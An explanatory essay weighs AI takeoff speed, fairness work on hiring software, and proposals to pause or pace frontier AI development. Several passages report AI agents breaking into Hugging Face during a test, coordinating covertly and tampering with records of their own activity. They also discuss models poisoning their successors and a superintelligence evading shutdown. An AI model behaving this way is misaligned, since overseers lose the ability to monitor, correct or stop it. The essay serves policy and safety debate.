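- **Innovation** turns the method into a product, such as a program that ranks job applicants.
- **Adoption** is a person's or company's decision to use the product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes in how firms work, in social norms and in the law.

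An intelligence explosion would directly speed up only invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, because each stage after invention has its own speed limits.

One of those limits is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

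Organisations also have to change how they work. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and then train and manage workers differently. Learning from the real world takes time too. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of trial and improvement, because mistakes on the road can kill people.

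If the transition is gradual, the statistician should take the hiring job. Screening software in the 2030s would change slowly enough for audits and court rulings to keep up, and some of it might still use methods she already knows how to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make such harms worse. However, regulators and courts cause some of the slowness they describe, so a government that repealed the rules on high-risk systems would also shorten the time available to fix those systems.

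### How far adoption has got

In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These were the best figures available when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They have since stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that instant access to a tool is not the same as meaningful use of it.

Generative AI reached 40% adoption within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that access to a chatbot costs far less than a computer did, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend with each. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by use. According to a review of their book in the online journal Jotwell, they count most advances in generative AI so far as invention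 and regard diffusion as still distant.

Even organizations that use AI heavily do not always replace people with it. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet Prospect magazine reports that the clinic employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them.

These figures describe the adoption of AI that still needs a lot of help. Factory owners had to reorganise their factories themselves because electric motors couldn't do it for them, and employers today have to redesign jobs partly because models don't learn on the job as a new employee would. Employers might have to do much less to prepare for an AI that could learn that way. Past adoption is therefore a better guide to the next few years of ordinary progress than to what would happen after a takeoff.

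### An explosion inside a few companies

Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The software feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe runs inside the companies that build AI, where most barriers that delay adoption elsewhere hardly apply. Their staff use and understand the tools they build, and can test many of the results on a computer. The loop can run without any change at hospitals or other workplaces. Low adoption in the wider economy is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion.

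Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they think that benefits and risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. An extraordinary model that nobody outside the company uses would change little. But a company's own models can do harm before anyone adopts them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A model that was far better at hacking, or that gave its owner a large advantage over governments, could affect millions of people who never chose to use it.

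An intelligence explosion might still depend on the wider economy for money. Training models is very expensive, and *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that companies must eventually justify the expense with income from customers. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who explained that he could not commit to a trillion dollars a year of computing in 2027 because a company that misjudged its growth by a single year would go bankrupt. Slow adoption could therefore cut off funding for a takeoff that needed several more years of investment, but it would do little to stop one that took six months and ran on chips the company already had.

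## The case for putting present injustices first

Some critics think the debate over how fast AI will advance is itself harmful because it draws attention, money and political effort away from the people whom existing systems hurt. If they are right, the statistician should take the hiring job without waiting to learn how fast a takeoff would be.

### What the critics have written

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper rejected the letter in *Statement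 from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that it addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They did agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers and immigrants who face automated border controls.

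The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who runs the research institute DAIR, went further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, it cannot settle whether a takeoff is near, and Good's argument is missing the same step whoever repeats it.

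More recent work by these critics relies less on that history. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to replace AGI with several specific goals. Its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who also signed the 2023 statement. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI* (2026), Gebru recommends small tools for well-defined tasks, such as those Te Hiku Media builds for the Māori language in New Zealand. In *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she told Scientific American that AI research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that its incentives should not come from companies or the military.

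Their case combines four arguments, and a near takeoff would affect each of them differently.

### Present harms are certain and a takeoff is not

The 2023 statement calls the dangers in the letter hypothetical. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* supports that view with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. On this argument, the statistician is choosing between helping job applicants who exist and preventing a disaster that may never happen.

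The survey is now weak evidence because it came before the advances in mathematics that changed Patel's mind. In the same survey, 84% said that the neural networks behind today's large models are not enough to achieve AGI, but neither answer rules out researchers finding better methods. Present harms are also less predictable than the argument implies. The racial gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit changed direction in most of the later models, so a remedy for one model's bias may not work for its successor.

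A more basic reply is that people often have good reason to act on dangers they consider unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule. Many of the patients they treat as possible heart attack cases turn out to be fine, but missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

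Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths.

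One objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even Erdil, who doubts that full automation will come soon, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. If one such explosion in twenty ended in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1%, the same as the engineers' estimate for a shuttle launch.

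We can use Price's rule to decide which risks to take seriously, but not to work out how much good the statistician could do. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. If her preparation reduced that risk by one part in a million, she would save 80 lives on average. If it reduced the risk by one part in a billion, she would save less than a tenth of a life on average, and the hiring job might easily do more good.

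The argument from certainty therefore fails if a takeoff within a few years is likely and people can still influence how it goes. The argument's defenders would have to show that the risk is extremely small or that preparation is useless to justify ignoring a takeoff. Price himself wants people to work on both present and future risks.

### Talk of AGI benefits the companies that build it

The second argument is about who gains from talk of AGI. The AI Now Institute calls AGI the "argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its promise to excuse almost any present harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change together and that AGI has a better chance. The promise of AGI also attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to act.

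Warnings of catastrophe can help companies too. Gebru and Torres argue in their 2024 paper, as summarized in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), that a company can present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while making unsafe products and gaining more power.

The critics also object to describing software as if it had a mind, because this hides the people who made the decisions. Gebru and colleagues insist that the people who build a system should be accountable for it. For instance, the sentence "agents broke into Hugging Face" leaves out the people at OpenAI who set up the test.

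A general-purpose system makes it even easier to avoid responsibility. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it should do. Gebru's example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. She says that older speech-recognition systems made mistakes but did not invent whole passages, as Whisper does. Doctors use Whisper for notes on patients. In one case she describes, it turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man with a knife who killed people.

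Epic's sepsis detector showed that a tool with a narrow purpose can still be unsafe. But because it was built only to detect sepsis, hospitals could count the cases it missed. When a recruiter asks a general chatbot to rank applicants, the developer may never have tested it for that, and can say that it was never meant for hiring.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most detailed reply to the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. They divide the claim into two premises:

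1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public attention towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. These effects distract people from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, but they usually played risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the premise predicts. As for the second premise, attention to one kind of harm can increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do little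 to keep a superintelligence under control.

Some of the evidence comes from internet searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations, and is less direct than experiments that measure people's concern for present harms after a warning of catastrophe. None of this evidence shows what companies tell legislators in private, where distraction from present harms could matter most.

Even if AI companies do benefit from talk of AGI, that isn't evidence about whether a takeoff is coming. Fire-alarm makers benefit from fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. But the point about responsibility becomes more important if a takeoff is near. A few executives could then, within months, make decisions that affect everyone, and the claim that nobody can stop the race would help them avoid answering for those decisions.

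### People whom AI already harms come first

Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her point is about fairness, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on the odds of a takeoff.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces part of the disagreement to different moral values. Researchers who study present harms tend to be egalitarians or prioritarians. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so they might rather help one unemployed person find work than help two well-paid managers get promoted. Researchers who study catastrophic risks lean towards utilitarianism, which adds up benefits across everyone, including future generations.

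But putting the worst-off first can also mean preparing for future harms. If a takeoff eliminated many jobs within months, the applicants whom screening software now rejects would be among the people with the least savings, so a prioritarian who expected this would have a strong reason to prepare for it. She would not need longtermism, which the 2023 statement blames for the focus on hypothetical risks, because a takeoff in two years would mostly affect people who are alive today.

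One version of the argument holds however likely a takeoff is. An employer that rejects an applicant because of her race owes her a remedy, and so may the company that supplied the hiring software. That obligation is no weaker because other people face a greater danger. However, it falls on those who did the wrong and on the courts that should hold them to account, so it does not determine which job a statistician who had no part in the wrong should take. If a takeoff is unlikely, she has good reason to put such applicants first. If it is likely, her choice depends on how much she could do about each problem and on whether injustices left uncorrected now would outlast the transition.

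The demand that affected people have a say also still applies, and it extends to everyone, because everyone would have a stake in a takeoff. That is a good reason not to leave the decisions to the companies involved.

### Enforcing rules now builds institutions for later

To enforce a rule against discriminatory hiring software, a government needs the power to demand a company's records, staff who can test a model, and courts willing to hold the company liable. It would need all of these to restrain a much more powerful system, and a regulator that has never stopped a hiring product is unlikely to start by stopping a company's most valuable model.

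People who disagree about a takeoff can accept this argument. Bristow and colleagues find that both groups of researchers support many of the same rules and worry that design flaws in today's technology will be harder to reverse later. The *Challenger* disaster also shows why practice matters, because NASA had procedures for hearing its engineers' warnings and those procedures still failed. Price points out that AI did not yet have any institutions for hearing such warnings.

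Some critics go further and conclude that there is little need for separate work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the "Argument from Human Frailty". According to this argument, AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, selfish or short-sighted. Society already has good reasons to guard against those failings, the critics argue, and doing so will also deal with the risk of catastrophe.

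Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" covers every mistake people make with technology, the argument's first step is true but useless for deciding what to do. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a superintelligence might escape control. People may also get only one chance to respond correctly. The most promising time to intervene is before a superintelligence exists, because afterwards it might find ways round attempts to shut it down. These points defeat the claim that no separate work is necessary and give governments another reason to build their powers early.

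In practice, only some of the experience carries over. A regulator who sends a model pairs of fictitious applicants learns very little about whether that model could shut down a power station. Enforcement is also slow, and courts and regulators may need many years to learn from cases like the one against Workday.

The argument is a strong reason to take the hiring job if a takeoff is ten or more years away, but if it is two years away, most of the benefit would come too late. Even then, the statistician could use hiring cases to press for powers that work against any dangerous system, such as the right to inspect a model before release and to halt its use.

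### How ordinary harms could add up to collapse

The four arguments mostly treat present harms and catastrophe as separate problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that ordinary harms could lead to catastrophe. She uses "existential risk" to mean the danger of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one suddenly, for example by seizing resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total can do permanent damage.

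Her illustration is set in 2040, after five kinds of harm have been growing together:

- **Manipulation:** personalised propaganda and fake recordings make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
- **Surveillance and lost trust:** people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and they stop trusting their institutions.
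- **Economic instability:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Violated rights:** governments and companies use AI to profile people unfairly, often with no explanation and no way to challenge the result.

The collapse happens without superintelligence, beginning with a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

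Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world's economies did recover from COVID-19. The step from a terrible collapse to a permanent one is therefore the weakest part of her case. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment, gives no probability for it and calls for computer simulations to test it.

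The pathway also supports some kinds of work on present harms more than others. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk could become existential, and unfair hiring plays only a small part in her story. Someone convinced by the story would have more reason to protect power grids or fight disinformation than to audit screening software.

A slow build-up until 2040 also requires that no takeoff comes first. If one is likely within a few years, the accumulative pathway may not have time to finish. The early damage could still matter, because a government that has lost its citizens' trust would find it harder to respond to a sudden takeoff.

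Kasirzadeh recommends preparing for decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, including international monitoring, and for accumulative risks through a network of many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find. An employment regulator in that network might be among the first to notice companies replacing large numbers of staff with AI, which could also be an early sign of a takeoff.

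## The case for solving control problems before capabilities grow

An employment regulator who misses a problem this year can correct it next year. Some researchers think a sudden takeoff would remove that second chance, so people must learn to control much more powerful AI before anyone builds it. They define control as the ability to keep a system doing what people intend, and to correct or stop it when it doesn't. If they are right, someone choosing between work on unfair hiring and work on AI control has a strong reason to choose control, because losing it could be permanent, whereas courts could still compensate unfairly rejected applicants years later.

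### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA redesigned the booster seals and flew shuttles again less than three years later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would not allow this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can be sure what a system will try to do in a new situation.
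2. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to overpower people.
3. Eventually a system will be strong enough, and the methods that worked on weaker systems must work on it the first time.
4. If they fail, the system can prevent people from correcting it, so nobody gets to apply the lesson.

The speed of takeoff matters most when developers rely on tests of earlier systems to judge whether a more capable one is safe. If AI improves slowly, the last system they test before the dangerous one will be almost as capable, and they will learn a lot from the tests. In a hard takeoff, a company might make several years' worth of progress in a few months, and the last system it had studied properly could be far weaker than the one it was running. A gradual takeoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a system might behave well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise.

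The Hugging Face break-in gives step 1 some support. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. But people found out and OpenAI could respond, so developers can still learn from this kind of failure. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly treat people well.

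The argument holds even if disaster is not certain. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the guest hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of success. Someone who accepted those odds would want a much better method before making the attempt.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

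Control could also weaken long before any system is strong enough to resist people. In an automated laboratory, a model might write the training data and code for its successor and help test it. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed model could "poison" the next one in this way, which could then pass the flaw on.

Even a low error rate adds up over many generations. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of picking up a serious flaw that nobody notices. After twenty models, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is only an illustration, and later checks might catch an earlier flaw. But the time available to examine each model would shrink from six months to 18 days if the twenty models arrived in one year instead of ten.

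People would probably get worse at finding such flaws too. Researchers learn to recognize a broken experiment by running experiments, and Chan and colleagues expect them to lose both this skill and the opportunity to use it as AI takes over the work. Companies could use other AI systems to check the work, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They accept that AI could also speed up safety research.

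### Stopping until control is solved

The strict form of this view is that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition lasting until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

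Under the statement, the ban would stay in place if scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence but most people still didn't want one. This gives the public a veto, which goes further than the say that Gebru and colleagues wanted for the people AI affects most.

Critics of a long halt reply that researchers can't learn to control systems they have never seen. When people made this argument in 2023, a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. Today's models give them much more to study, but the critics still have a point. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as the behaviour of large groups of agents. For example, nobody could have observed 1,200 agents organising a break-in if the models had been incapable of it.

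One reply to the forum post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* points out that researchers have hardly worked on alignment theory, the study of how to make an AI's goals match what people intend. They could do so during a pause. If that work stalled for lack of better models, developers could end the pause and increase capabilities slowly. This is a good answer to the claim that a pause would be useless, but it concedes that a pause might have to end before researchers have solved the problem.

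### Slowing down instead

Under the pacing version of this view, capabilities may grow only as fast as control improves. Amodei defends it in two essays from autumn 2026. The first proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while keeping limits on chip exports. In the second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay AI's benefits, but wants the industry to slow down.

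The second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to build its successors, and control the overall pace of progress. The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

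OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants to slow down without halting altogether. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that he proposed improving alignment and monitoring while coordinating slowdowns whenever confidence in safety is too low. He thinks responsible scaling commitments, in which companies promise stronger safeguards for more capable models, should become safety standards that companies must meet before continuing.

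Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from both companies, propose a wider set of powers for governments:

- **Seeing what is happening:** companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast models improve and what goes wrong inside the company.
- **Controlling the pace:** governments could require safeguards before a company scales up automated research, limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, and prepare to halt particular work in data centres.
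- **Containing risky systems:** companies would run some tests on networks with no connection to the outside world.
- **Changing direction:** tax breaks, prizes and access to chips would reward safety research and useful work such as finding treatments for neglected diseases.
- **Avoiding conflict:** countries would share information about incidents, rehearse a crisis in war games and develop ways to check that others keep their agreements.

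The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's version of pacing far too timid. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have given the slower speed as 85.

### How much time a delay buys

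Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a statement by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining, from November to January, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, applies research results but produces few new ones. During the delay, researchers keep improving methods and data with the models they already have. The January run can use what they learn, so it produces a better model than the November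 run would have and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period achieves more because it slows the research itself. Lifland applied the project's takeoff model to waits of two lengths. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

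| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Each wait sets the company back only a little, but the delays add up because every new model has to wait. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Lifland's figures are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

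These estimates measure only how much later powerful AI arrives. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve the model's alignment and security, and a better-protected model could matter much more than three extra days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But the estimates show that postponing a training run gives everyone outside the company almost no extra time.

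### Christiano's call for a pause, and the problem of rivals

A longer delay would have to stop the research as well. Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff in 2018, now wants companies to stop part of their research. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

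Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving the algorithms for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until they can protect the results from theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thinks companies need better security before any later slowdown, because if one of them saw its models going wrong and slowed down, a rival could steal the models or methods and carry on. He expects the security repairs to take months, perhaps six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view.

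The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection has some force. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause on Christiano's timetable could use up the whole lead. Christiano replies that companies don't really have a lead if China can steal their work. That seems right about theft, but China could also catch up through its own research while American companies improved their security.

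Despite competition, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some advanced training by September after their agents attacked outside systems, and Anthropic's halt lasted several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his proposal, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when an intelligence explosion is likely, but both want the United States to stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary.

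A deal would require each side to verify how the other was using its chips, and Chan and colleagues say governments still need to prepare the tools for this. The strict form therefore depends on an agreement that does not yet exist, while the steps a company can take alone gain weeks or months.

### What "solved" would mean and who would decide

Nobody can test a system in every situation it will face, so "solved" has to mean something short of proof. An older forum post, *We're not ready*, suggests a moving standard, under which developers would pause until they knew how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again before going any further. This cycle might last for decades.

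"Negligible" is hard to define. Price's very crude limit was one catastrophe in ten million. To be 95% confident that a risk is below that, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure, and every trial would have to resemble the real situation. Developers cannot run those trials on a superintelligence before it exists. They would instead need to understand why a system behaves as it does well enough to predict what a stronger one would do. Mowshowitz has not yet seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

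The reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* is that if nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell when it is safe to continue either. Both sides lack this evidence, but continuing by mistake could do permanent harm, whereas pausing by mistake would delay AI's benefits.

Companies are poorly placed to certify themselves. In a 2026 retrospective that shares their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recall that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the company did not begin to admit this until the end of July. A two-month delay would be long in a hard takeoff. Pachocki suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the mandatory standards he wants, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

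Under a proposal by annawang, a company would send an auditor a "hash", a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety tests. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to stop one that is already doing damage. The rule makes it hard to swap in a different model after the tests, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

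Lifland expects judgements about these risks to remain contested because the science of measuring them is immature. His group prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips more easily than assess a model's intentions, but staying within a limit on chips does not show that the resulting model is safe.

Whoever makes these decisions would gain a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Stronger security could also let fewer people see what a company is building, whereas Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish more. Auditors could inspect models without releasing the secrets that Christiano wants to protect, but the public would then have to trust the auditors. The AI Futures Project tries to address the problem with a plan, described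 in Axios' *First look* (2026), that would delay superintelligence until 2040 while requiring more openness from companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. That makes a slowdown politically safer, but it also means more parties have to keep to the agreement.

### Would the extra time help fairness work?

How much a delay would help the statistician depends on its length. Three days would make no difference to a ten-year effort. The 126 days from a 60-day waiting period would let her do about 3% more of it. A delay until 2040 would let her finish, and applicants could benefit for about three years before superintelligence arrived.

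A long pause might also make her work easier. The racial gap in OpenAI's models changed direction in fourteen months, so an audit can be out of date before a court considers it. If companies stopped improving their models, her results would stay valid for longer. The pause Christiano wants would not have quite this effect, because companies could still release new products based on existing methods. Employers could also keep using unfair tools throughout a pause, and applicants would gain nothing unless someone used the time to challenge the tools.

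Some of the new powers could serve both purposes. An evaluator with an employee's access could check a model for discrimination as well as for attempts to escape control, but only if the law required it. Amodei's risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, but he does not mention discrimination. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A state could then add tests for unfair hiring to the safety inspections, and the statistician could help design them.

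## The case for building first and using AI to solve problems

Delay would also lead to more deaths. As Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and ageing. A 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and at that rate about 21 million people would die in that time. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, it would be a mistake to wait for people to solve other problems first. The same argument applies to social problems. A ten-year effort to make hiring software fairer may be a poor use of time if AI could soon do the same work in a month.

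### What AI might achieve

Amodei made this case at length two years before he called for slowing down. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and estimated that in its first five to ten years it could achieve 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology and medicine.

Amodei reasoned that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. These discoveries seem to depend more on talent than on money, because the same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei therefore thought that many brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.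 He doubted that they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments depend on the results of others. He expected clinical trials to delay progress less than people fear. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

This is much slower than a hard takeoff. If such an AI arrived in two years, the full medical gains would come seven to twelve years from now, around the time the statistician would finish her hiring project. Someone who accepts the forecast still has good reason to work on problems that will hurt people in the meantime.

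Amodei was less confident about social problems. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He hoped AI could help poor countries grow far faster, but thought corruption and weak institutions might prevent it. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. Some of his ideas were more modest, such as an AI that helps people claim every public benefit they are legally entitled to.

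He has since put more emphasis on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explained that the earlier essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still supported building powerful AI and believed it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, now counting from the present, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

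### How long it is worth waiting

The 21 million deaths in 126 days are about 0.27% of the world's population. A delay of that length would prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 0.27 percentage points.

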